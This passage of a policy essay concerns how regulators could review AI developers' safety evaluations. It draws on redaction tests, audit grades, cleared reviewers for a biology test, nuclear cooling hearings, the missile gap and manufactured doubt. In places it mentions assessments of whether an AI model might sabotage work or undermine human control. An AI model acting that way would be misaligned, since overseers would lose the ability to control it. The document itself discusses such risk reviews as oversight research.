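Developers may also want to delay publication. In its principles for assessors, issued in September 2026, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The protocol it published in November also provides for disclosure periods.

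Delaying publication makes sense when an evaluator has found a way round a model's safeguards that criminals could use the next day. It makes much less sense when the evaluator has found that a test allowed too few attempts, because attackers gain nothing from that criticism. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction. It promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers could exploit and that can feasibly be fixed, and treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. A regulator should make the same distinction and set a fixed limit on any delay, so that a developer cannot hold back a criticism until after the model's release.

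Confidentiality is harder to protect when an exercise involves several developers, because each company's secrets would interest the others. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

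Readers can rely more on such assurances in a mature field. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Auditors of company accounts can keep their working papers private partly because other accountants know what an audit involves. Readers learn less from an AI evaluator's verdict if experts disagree about how to reach one. This objection is strongest for risks such as loss of control, and weaker for a biology test with fixed questions and a scoring rule, because a second expert can repeat the grading.

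### Four tests for a redaction

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* shows how an outsider can check a developer's redactions. The report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft and answered its questions in a shared chat channel. METR then applied four tests to the five passages that Anthropic planned to remove.

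1. Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave?
3. Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does any redaction bear on a point where the reviewer substantially disagrees with the company?

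Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that part of one passage could be made public with little harm.

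The materiality test is too narrow by itself, because a redacted passage may be the main support for a conclusion the reviewer accepts. METR dealt with this by also stating that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. A regulator should require both statements.

Testing the redactions also misses information that was never in the report. METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points and dropped some criticisms because of the answers. It marked where private correspondence had changed its view but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published that information. Anthropic also revised its report after seeing METR's first draft. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see what its criticism changed. It recommended the earlier review, which assesses the report as METR first received it.

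METR could criticise a redaction but could not overrule it. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR reworded one minor point as a result. During this pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. A regulator could require the developer to justify each redaction, let the reviewer apply the four tests, and leave the decision to an official with no stake in the model's release.

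A public version can pass all four tests and still mislead people. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

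The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to the threshold. The rounding that the Commerce Department allows could also obscure this, since 1.97 is within 10 per cent of figures both above and below two. So a regulator should add a fifth test: whether someone who reads only the public version would form the same view of how close the model is to a threshold as someone who reads everything.

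### Grading the audit and narrowing the claim

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an audit can establish. The first level is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, at which auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation.

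At the fourth and highest level, auditors would check continuously and could rule out deception by the developer about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. For material too sensitive to hand over, they suggest letting only part of the audit team read it on the developer's premises, or having an AI system analyse or summarise it. An AI summary would need checking, because it could leave out an important transcript.

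The levels would stop a company from presenting a brief inspection as a full audit. But each level describes a whole audit, and secrecy often affects only one piece of evidence. A team could have excellent access to a company's monitoring records and none to its biology test.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes attaching the grade to each claim instead. Researchers would list every safety claim in a paper, along with the evidence needed to check it, and assign each claim to a tier. The proposal is meant for a leading machine-learning conference, but a regulator could adapt it.

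| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to repeat the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and reasons for the redactions | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, and not a claim that a model is below a threshold |

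Reviewers could reject the tier that the researchers chose. Otherwise a company might call ordinary test settings hazardous to avoid publishing them.

Requiring developers to narrow a claim when nobody can review its evidence follows the same logic as the Classified Information Procedures Act, under which a party may keep evidence secret but cannot then rely on it. The rule gives developers a reason to find a safe way of showing their evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that even a confidential panel might be unable to see some evidence, such as live tests of a model's help with weapons. That may be too pessimistic, since governments already vet people to handle dangerous biological and nuclear information. The rule would have little effect if a developer could withdraw its claim and release the model anyway, so a regulator would have to make the release depend on a claim that someone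 has checked.

### One biological test, two reviewers

Suppose a developer removes its model's refusals, gives the model 100 laboratory problems, and sets its capability threshold at 50 correct answers. The model gets 38 right and 50 wrong, and runs out of time on the other 12. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold.

The problems and answers could help someone make a weapon, so only a cleared microbiologist reads them, in a secure room at a government laboratory. A statistician who specialises in testing sees the time limit, the number of attempts, the tools, the grading rules, and the result for each problem under a code number. The developer should not add the topic of each problem, because a list of topics on which the model did well would show an attacker where the model could help. The test settings may be trade secrets, so the statistician signs a protective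 order that forbids working for a competing developer for a year.

Similar roles already exist separately. OpenAI has asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of a model that does not refuse requests. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating an expensive test. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their feedback and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

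| Possible objection | Cleared microbiologist | Statistician |
|---|---|---|
| The problems have little to do with making a weapon | Can raise it | Cannot judge |
| Graders rejected answers that would work | Can raise it | Can only ask how often graders disagreed |
| The model had too little time or too few attempts | Can see where it got stuck | Can raise it |
| The score is too uncertain to support the conclusion | May need help | Can raise it |
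| The developer left out some test runs | Cannot tell without a complete log | Cannot tell without a complete log |

The microbiologist finds that nine of the 50 wrong answers describe methods that would work but were missing from the answer key. Counting them as correct raises the score from 38 to 47, still below the threshold of 50. The statistician notices that 12 problems were left unfinished. With the developer's score of 38, the model would have to solve all 12 to reach the threshold, which seems unlikely, but with the corrected score it would need only three. Neither objection alone casts much doubt on the developer's conclusion, but together they justify another run with a longer time limit.

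To combine the objections, the microbiologist has to tell the statistician about the nine answers without revealing the methods. The microbiologist writes a gist that lists the answers' code numbers and states that each answer describes a workable method missing from the key. A security officer who does not work for the developer checks that the gist contains nothing hazardous. The statistician should send questions to the microbiologist before the reading begins. Unlike a British special advocate, the microbiologist should also be able to take further questions later, through the security officer.

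The statistician and the public still have to trust the microbiologist's judgment of the nine answers, so a second cleared microbiologist should grade all 50 wrong answers without seeing the first one's verdicts. If the two agree on only four of the nine and find no others, the score is 42, and the model would have to solve eight of the unfinished problems to reach the threshold. That would weaken the case for another run, but one with a longer time limit would cost so little that the regulator should probably order it anyway.

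The regulator can publish the original score, the corrected range of 42 to 47, the number of unfinished problems and the result of the new run without revealing any of the problems. Both reviewers should agree on that summary before the decision, since the Team B leaks showed how one side's account can spread when the public has no agreed one. If the developer refuses to let any cleared reviewer read the problems, it can still report that the model scored 38 on a test no outsider has checked, but should not be able to use that score as proof that the model is below the threshold.

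## Cross-examining the evidence: the emergency core cooling hearings, 1971–1973

Once reviewers have seen the evidence, they can test it by questioning the people who produced it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, let outsiders do this during 135 days of hearings in 1972 and 1973. Critics doubted that emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors would work. The hearings revealed that some of the AEC's own experts shared these doubts, and the AEC then tightened its rules slightly.

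### How emergency cooling became the last safeguard

A reactor's fuel still produces heat after shutdown because radioactive material in it keeps decaying. Water normally carries this heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the emergency core cooling system has to pump in more water quickly, or the fuel may melt.

Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. Utilities then began ordering much larger reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes orders for plants of up to 1,100 megawatts when operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. The larger cores would produce more heat after a shutdown, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion, so a molten core might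 melt through the floor or cause an explosion that broke the walls.

An AEC task force led by William Ergen, a safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, acknowledged this danger in October 1967. Protecting the public now depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on a cooling system that nobody had tested in a real accident. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), Ergen and a minority of the members thought many of the group's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". They considered publishing a dissent but dropped the idea when the other members, half a dozen of whom came from industry, agreed to some revisions. The published report called existing cooling systems reliable enough.

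The AEC planned to settle the matter with LOFT, a small experimental reactor in Idaho from which researchers would deliberately drain the cooling water. In 1967 the contractor expected to begin tests with nuclear fuel in 1971. By early 1970 the AEC had postponed them to late 1974 because of poor management, a redesign, strict quality rules and a shortage of money. The AEC was spending more of its safety budget on a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. Reactor manufacturers thought much of the AEC's safety research was unnecessary.

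### A nine-inch core

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept this water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it left through the break that had drained the model.

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144. It had one loop of pipe to carry water, while a commercial reactor had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. The tests could not show that a real system would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and the AEC was licensing reactors based on the same kind of calculations. One of the scientists told a reporter that they felt fairly sure they could flood a real core, but could not put a number on the margin of safety.

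Oak Ridge scientists were finding problems with the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Hot zirconium reacts with steam and becomes brittle. If the tubes shatter and the core collapses, emergency water can no longer flow between them. Manufacturers maintained that the cladding would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but at Oak Ridge it became significantly more brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

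The AEC tried to keep all this to itself. It did not inform the congressional committee that oversaw it until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. Meanwhile, the head of an internal AEC task force had learned that the Idaho team had dismantled the model to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the 12 researchers on that work were likely to lose their jobs.

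On 19 June the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling, without waiting for the task force's final report. Congressional hearings on licensing were due to start three days later, and more than 50 plant applications were under review. The criteria took account of the Idaho tests. Manufacturers had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing pressure would be lost, and show by calculation that the cladding would still stay below 2,300°F. Some plants would have to reduce their power, including two reactors in Florida by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent. But Walker and Wellock think the AEC's haste supported its critics' charge that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety.

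### The parties and the rules

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called the interim criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Opponents of individual plants could raise the same objection in every licensing case, so the AEC decided to hold one hearing for all the cases. It opened on 27 January 1972 in Bethesda, Maryland.

*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) notes that all the members of the hearing board were AEC employees. The board consisted of a lawyer, who presided, and two members with doctorates. It took the evidence and the AEC's commissioners made the decision, so the agency that had written the criteria also ran the hearing and judged the result. The main parties were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of electric utilities and a coalition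 of about 60 citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for which Ford and Kendall wrote their book, provided the coalition's technical expertise.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) is the fullest official description of the procedure, but it is also one party's closing argument. Each party could question the others' witnesses and ask for the documents those witnesses relied on. Nobody could subpoena witnesses. The citizens' coalition's questions took up more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days, and the transcript eventually exceeded 22,000 pages.

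The commissioners and the board excluded from the hearings what might cause an accident, how likely one was, and what would happen if the emergency system failed. The parties had to assume that a large pipe had already broken and address only whether the criteria would ensure that the core stayed cool. The staff argued that these rulings could not harm anyone, since critics could raise the excluded subjects in licensing cases or ask for another rule. Critics could do so in principle, but few citizens' groups could afford a second proceeding on this scale.

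### What the insiders revealed

Documents and witnesses showed that experts inside the AEC disagreed about the interim criteria. The commissioners released internal memoranda that they could legally have withheld, many of which criticised the position their staff was defending. The staff said the parties received well over 50,000 pages.

The AEC's regulatory staff presented 13 witnesses to support its position. It also presented five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the company then running the Idaho research, and some of these 12 disagreed with the staff on technical points. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, rejected much of the staff's original position, and their views also went into the record. Time magazine wrote that the AEC's assurances were not as secure as they sounded.

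These people made good witnesses because they had done the experiments or checked the calculations themselves and knew the weak points. They also had something to lose, since the AEC funded both laboratories. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had supported his scientists' concerns about reactor safety and lost his post in 1973 after clashes with the AEC and its supporters in Congress. He had quarrelled with them over other matters too, but other scientists would have noticed what happened to him.

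The dissenters partly won the argument. In October 1972 the staff filed new testimony that foreshadowed stricter limits. It had asked all its consultants for comments and published their comments, along with more than 100 pages of notes from their discussions. The hearing may not have been the only cause of the change, because Oak Ridge was producing new data at the time. But the AEC had known of some of those results before it chose 2,300°F, and its staff had then spent months defending that figure in public.

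The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose outside specialists reviewed the safety of each reactor, avoided questioning in person. It gave its advice only in written consensus reports, and its chairman, Siess (1972), told the AEC in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that no member should take part personally. The citizens' coalition wanted all 15 members to testify, but the AEC allowed only written questions. In one answer the committee conceded that some parts of the cooling analysis had not yet been proven conservative, though it still thought reactors could operate without undue risk. If a member had testified, the coalition could have asked which parts, and whether everyone on the committee was equally comfortable with them.

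### From a crushed ring to a federal limit

The most important changes were to the limits on how hot the cladding could get, and how much of it could oxidise, before the emergency water cooled it. Hache and Chung, in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, use the hearing's records to trace how the AEC arrived at these limits.

At Oak Ridge, D. O. Hobson heated cladding tubes in steam, dropped them into water and cut them into short rings. He crushed some rings slowly and others with a sudden blow to see whether they were still ductile enough to bend before they broke, because cladding that snapped without bending might shatter in a reactor. The oxidised tubes had two brittle layers, oxide on the surface and oxygen-rich metal beneath it, while the metal further in gave the tube its strength. In the slow tests at 135°C, roughly the temperature of the water that would refill a core, rings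 lost their ductility once the brittle layers made up about 44 per cent of the original wall.

The staff converted this result into a quantity that is easier to calculate, the share of the wall that would be consumed if all the absorbed oxygen formed oxide. According to the standard equation for the reaction between zirconium and steam, limiting this share to 17 per cent keeps the brittle layers below 44 per cent. For a wall 0.635 millimetres thick, 17 per cent is about a tenth of a millimetre. One of the manufacturers, Combustion Engineering, had crushed rings of its own, and only those oxidised beyond 17 per cent failed. The commissioners noted the "remarkable uniformity of opinion" about this figure among parties who agreed on little else.

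An oxidation limit was not enough by itself. Six of the Oak Ridge samples had spent only two minutes at 2,400°F, and more than 65 per cent of the wall was still in the inner layer that was supposed to be ductile, yet all six snapped. This layer can dissolve more oxygen at higher temperatures, which makes it brittle too. The staff therefore proposed a maximum of 2,200°F, and the commissioners agreed that the data would not support a higher one.

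In other experiments, researchers had plunged hot, oxidised cladding into water to imitate the arrival of emergency cooling, and the cladding generally survived. The commissioners called these quench tests "reassuring" but declined to base the limit on them. The test pieces were free to shrink as they cooled, but in a reactor, grids hold the rods and neighbouring rods may press against them. Relying on the quench tests would have meant assuming that somebody knew all the forces on the fuel during an accident. The commissioners did not think anybody did, and metal that can still bend is more likely to survive forces that nobody has calculated.

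The AEC announced the final rule in December 1973, two and a half years after the interim criteria.

| Subject | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any one point | No figure, but the cladding had to cool before it became too brittle | 17 per cent of the wall |
| Cladding that swells or bursts | No explicit requirement to calculate the effects | Calculations must include the effects |
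| Water flow in the hottest part of the core | Average flow multiplied by 0.8 | A more realistic calculation |

The rule also kept the interim limit of 1 per cent on how much of the core's cladding could react with water or steam. Walker and Wellock call the revisions "small but important". The 100°F reduction mattered because the Oak Ridge samples had shown how quickly the metal deteriorated a little above the new temperature limit.

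### Too weak or too strict?

Views at the hearing ranged from support for a limit of 2,700°F to a call for a near-moratorium on new licences. The manufacturers and utilities all considered the staff's revised criteria conservative, and many experts thought they were too conservative. Critics mainly complained that the rule still relied on computer models that no full-scale test had confirmed.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the group Friends of the Earth, who had not taken part in the hearing, asked the AEC to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. Judge Robinson (1975), in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, noted that the vast majority of witnesses at the hearing thought the interim criteria gave reasonable assurance of safety. Their testimony was a fair reason not to close the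 plants while the AEC was still finishing the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the criteria were right, because most of the parties calling witnesses built, owned or regulated reactors.

A committee of the American Physical Society gave each side some support in 1975. According to FAS Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), the committee had no reason to doubt that emergency cooling would work in most circumstances, and it found that many, perhaps most, reactor design specialists thought the criteria too strict. But the experiments did not convincingly show that the criteria were cautious about the cooling system as a whole, even if each separate assumption was. The parts might interact in ways that nobody had tested, as the steam and water had in Idaho.

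LOFT ran its first test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. In this and later tests of large pipe breaks, the emergency water reached the core and the cladding stayed below 2,200°F. LOFT was far smaller than a commercial reactor, so the tests could not settle every question about scale, but they made the nine-inch result look much less alarming. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, let companies use realistic calculations instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, provided they accounted for the uncertainty. It kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17 per cent. The industry therefore seems to have been right that the required calculations were too strict, but that did not mean the cladding could safely get hotter.

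Japanese experiments in the early 1980s supported the commissioners' decision about the quench tests. The researchers clamped oxidised tubes so they could not shrink as the water cooled them. These tubes broke after much less oxidation than free ones, and the 17 per cent limit was just strict enough to protect them. A limit based on free tubes could have been too lenient. Hache and Chung are unsure whether the clamping was realistic or too severe, and nobody could have known in 1973.

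The hearing also missed the effect of hydrogen on cladding. Cladding can absorb hydrogen as well as oxygen, either during long use or near a burst during an accident. Later tests found that above about 700 parts per million of hydrogen, cladding could become brittle even when less than 17 per cent of it had oxidised. Hache and Chung conclude that the parties had not understood this. Months of hostile questions and tens of thousands of pages did not reveal the effect, because nobody had done the experiment that would have shown it.

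The limits are still under discussion because the American industry wants to keep fuel in reactors for longer. In *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) explain that the two limits were stand-ins for the real aim, a core that water can still cool. The rule states that aim separately to protect against unforeseen kinds of failure. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the existing tests on heavily used fuel may not apply to every accident, partly because researchers inherited from early experiments a standard heating rate that does not match real conditions.

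The hearing's narrow scope was also a weakness, because it spent a year and a half on large pipe breaks and assumed that the equipment would run as intended. In 1975 the physicists criticised regulators for studying a few standard accidents in great detail and neglecting others, and noted that operators' errors caused 15 per cent of abnormal events. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor slowly lost water. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

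### Lawyers or experts?

Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper, who studied citizens' groups in nuclear hearings for a 1974 book, doubted that a trial-like procedure was a good way to settle technical questions. The AEC had similar complaints, though it was also the main target of the questioning. Less than a month into the hearing, its commissioners issued an order criticising the slow pace and lack of attention to substance. AEC staff later complained of "seemingly interminable arguments" between lawyers.

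In *Regulators and Experts* (1977), Miller proposed that experts, instead of lawyers, should cross-examine other experts. He thought scientists would be more careful in front of their peers, and that two specialists could quickly work out where they really disagreed. Officials would also hear the answers without a lawyer's framing. He worried most that the experts would drift into obscure points irrelevant to the decision. More than half of the 22 federal agencies he surveyed did not allow the practice, and only one, the International Trade Commission, used it often.

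Chief Judge David Bazelon had made a related suggestion in August 1973, in a case about reactor fuel that had become denser in use, a problem the hearing board had ruled out of scope. As ELR's *Friends of the Earth v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973) reports, he let the plants continue to operate. For less urgent cases, he suggested that the AEC hear experts with opposing views and allow some cross-examination.

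Miller is probably right about questions such as whether clamped tubes behave like free ones, where a lawyer may not notice that an answer is incomplete. Lawyers are better at finding out who knew about a result, when they knew, and whether someone changed a report afterwards. Much of the damage to the AEC's credibility came from facts like these. A review could let specialists question each other on the measurements, and give a lawyer a fixed, much shorter time to ask about the history of the documents.

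### What an AI review could copy

The questioning worked best when the critics had insiders as witnesses, internal documents and a quantity that several laboratories could measure. Reviews of AI models have some of all three.

A developer's own staff know which test runs it discarded and who objected to the conclusion. Some outside evaluators can now talk to these employees, but the developer may limit what they publish about it. A regulator could instead require the developer to name the people who ran the test. It could then question them without their managers present and penalize any retaliation. It should also call scientists from government AI institutes that have tested the model themselves. They come closest to the Oak Ridge witnesses, who had data that did not come from the manufacturers.

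Access to documents is the weakest point, because AI evaluators generally see only what their contracts allow. The AEC's basic rule would help only a little, because it covered documents on which a witness relied, and a developer does not rely on a test run it discarded. Many of the most revealing papers in 1972 were memoranda that the AEC released voluntarily, under heavy public pressure. An AI regulator should have the power to demand everything that concerns a finding, including drafts, discarded runs and objections, with a protective order for trade secrets.

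AI reviews do have measurable quantities, such as the share of laboratory problems a model solves, but only the developer can supply its model with the refusals removed. Any competent laboratory can buy zirconium tubing and crush rings of it, as Oak Ridge, Combustion Engineering and later Argonne National Laboratory all did. A model's score is also harder to interpret than the result of a cladding test. Engineers could explain step by step how brittle cladding leads to a blocked core. Nobody can yet explain in the same way why a model that solves 50 problems out of 100 gives an attacker real help and one that solves 40 does not.

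Cross-examination can expose that gap, but new experiments are needed to close it. Until then, an AI threshold should specify the tools, number of attempts and computing time for which it holds, and the regulator should require a new test when any of these changes substantially. The 17 per cent limit was similarly tied to its test conditions, since it was sound for the cladding that Hobson crushed but less sound for cladding with a high hydrogen content.

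## Setting the burden of proof: worst-case estimates and manufactured doubt

Even good questioning can leave the evidence inconclusive, as it did on parts of emergency cooling in 1973. The burden of proof determines which side loses when that happens. The law put it on the manufacturer in the aspartame case, and some AI bills now assign it too. But reviewers can shift the burden without any change in the law by how they report uncertain evidence. Challengers told to find danger may gradually replace their best estimate with the most alarming one they cannot rule out, which is called worst-case drift. In manufactured doubt, challengers who have a reason to find uncertainty may deliberately exaggerate it to delay or weaken regulation.

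### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two months after its first test of an intercontinental missile. Until then, American intelligence agencies had expected the first operational Soviet missiles in 1960 or 1961, a forecast Garthoff considers fairly accurate. In December 1957 they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four.

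A later estimate in the State Department's collection was 140–200 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, and every agency thought more than 200 unlikely. Even the low end was 35 times the true number. In June 1961 the Air Force still expected the Soviet Union to have up to 1,450 missiles by mid-1966, a total the Soviets did not reach until 1971. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer deployed missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

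The agencies had little information, and Garthoff thinks they filled the gaps with assumptions that leaned towards the worst case because this seemed prudent. They were unsure how well Soviet tests had gone, how many missiles Soviet factories could build and how hard Soviet leaders would push. Moderately cautious assumptions about each of these can combine into an extreme forecast that nobody deliberately chose. For example, an analyst might assume a value for each that is so bad that the truth has only one chance in five of being at least as bad. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them will be that bad is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

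The Air Force also misread a long pause in Soviet missile testing in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the pause meant technical trouble, but the Air Force took it as a sign that the missile worked and deployment had begun. Team B later reasoned in much the same way when it treated the absence of a submarine-detection system as a possible sign of a secret one. In 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviets had deployed only a few of the missiles and were waiting for a better design.

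Garthoff points out that policymakers should have decided whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but nobody asked them directly. Analysts sometimes decided for them by hedging, reasoning that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only bring too much insurance. That policy is defensible, but because it was built into the forecast, a president who read "up to 500" could not tell how much of the number was based on evidence and how much was insurance. He might then add a safety margin of his own. Overestimating also carried a less obvious risk, because American reactions to the forecasts could influence how many weapons the Soviets built.

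### "Doubt is our product"

In January 1954, American cigarette companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research into smoking and health, and said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. The documents showed that a chemist at R. J. Reynolds had reviewed the studies in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from the British industry toured North American companies and laboratories, and reported that all but one of the people they met thought smoking caused the disease.

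A 1969 memo from another company, Brown & Williamson, contained the phrase "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best means of competing with the facts in the public's mind. The companies did not have to show that cigarettes were safe, because they could keep selling them as long as the question seemed open. Much of the research they funded was competent, but a good deal of it examined other possible causes of disease, such as heredity. When experimenters produced tumours by painting tar on mice, the industry objected that mice differ from people. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

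Slow acceptance of a danger does not prove that anyone is manufacturing doubt. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because strict rules help people with different biases to agree. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach a consensus. Unlike the cigarette companies, which kept asking for a different result, an honest sceptic can say in advance which result would settle the matter.

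### Five scientists and a climate report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The group argued in its July report that the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate are probably less severe than many scientists believe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report in proposing to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding" that these gases threaten public health. Federal limits on the gases depend on that finding.

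More than 85 climate scientists answered with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies, including some they had written themselves. In September, the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. But no neutral panel heard the two sides question each other. One of the five members, the physicist Steven Koonin, had proposed in 2017 that a "red team" should criticise official climate assessments and a "blue team" should reply, but the department organised only the criticism.

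The Environmental Defense Fund sued in August, together with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had questioned the nuclear industry's witnesses in 1972. They argued that the Climate Working Group had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on balanced membership and public meetings. The government replied that the group had met only to "exchange facts or information", which the law exempts. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported that Judge William Young rejected this defence in September. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. TribLive reported that the released records indicate the group held at least 18 secret meetings.

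In January 2026 Young declared that the group had been subject to the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he considered the release of the records a sufficient remedy and dismissed the EPA from the case because he had seen no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. By then the department had disbanded the group. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February.

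The judge ruled on procedure, so his decision does not show that the report was wrong. There is also no evidence that the five scientists were insincere, as the cigarette companies were, because the scientists had held similar views for years. But an official can still manufacture doubt by appointing only people who already have sincere doubts.

### Where the caution belongs

Worst-case drift and manufactured doubt both involve confusing how likely a danger is with how likely it must be to justify action. A simple rule separates the two. Let p be the probability that an AI model has a dangerous capability, C the cost of safeguards, and L the expected loss if the model has the capability and the developer releases it without safeguards. The expected loss from releasing the model without safeguards is then p × L, while safeguards cost C whether or not the model has the capability. A regulator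 should therefore require safeguards when p is greater than C/L.

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent. At a probability of 3 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5, so the safeguards are worth having even though they are almost certainly unnecessary. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than C and does not justify them. If the safeguards prevent only half the loss, rather than all of it as assumed here, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. L also has to allow for the chance that nobody will try to misuse the model.

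Suppose a reviewer's best estimate of p is 0.5 per cent, but the reviewer multiplies it by five "to be safe" and reports 2.5 per cent. The regulator compares this with the 2 per cent threshold and requires safeguards. The reviewer has lowered the real threshold to 0.4 per cent without telling anyone. If a second person in the chain also multiplies by five, the threshold falls to 0.08 per cent. A reviewer who demands near-certainty raises the threshold.

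| What the reviewer reports | Real threshold for p | Value of L that would justify it, if C is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate | 2% | 50 |
| Five times the best estimate | 0.4% | 250 |
| A tenth of the best estimate, because nobody has proved the danger | 20% | 5 |
| No danger until 95 per cent sure | 95% | About 1.05 |

The last row makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is hardly worse than adding needless safeguards. Few people who insist on proof would openly defend that assumption.

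Caution therefore belongs in the threshold, and the estimate should remain a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. An official who finds 2 per cent too lax can argue in public that L is really 100 and halve the threshold. Critics can then dispute the 100, which they could not do if the caution were an undisclosed multiplier in the estimate. Officials can also score best estimates against what later happens, whereas a reviewer who gives only the worst case can always say that it might have happened.

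### When nobody can estimate p

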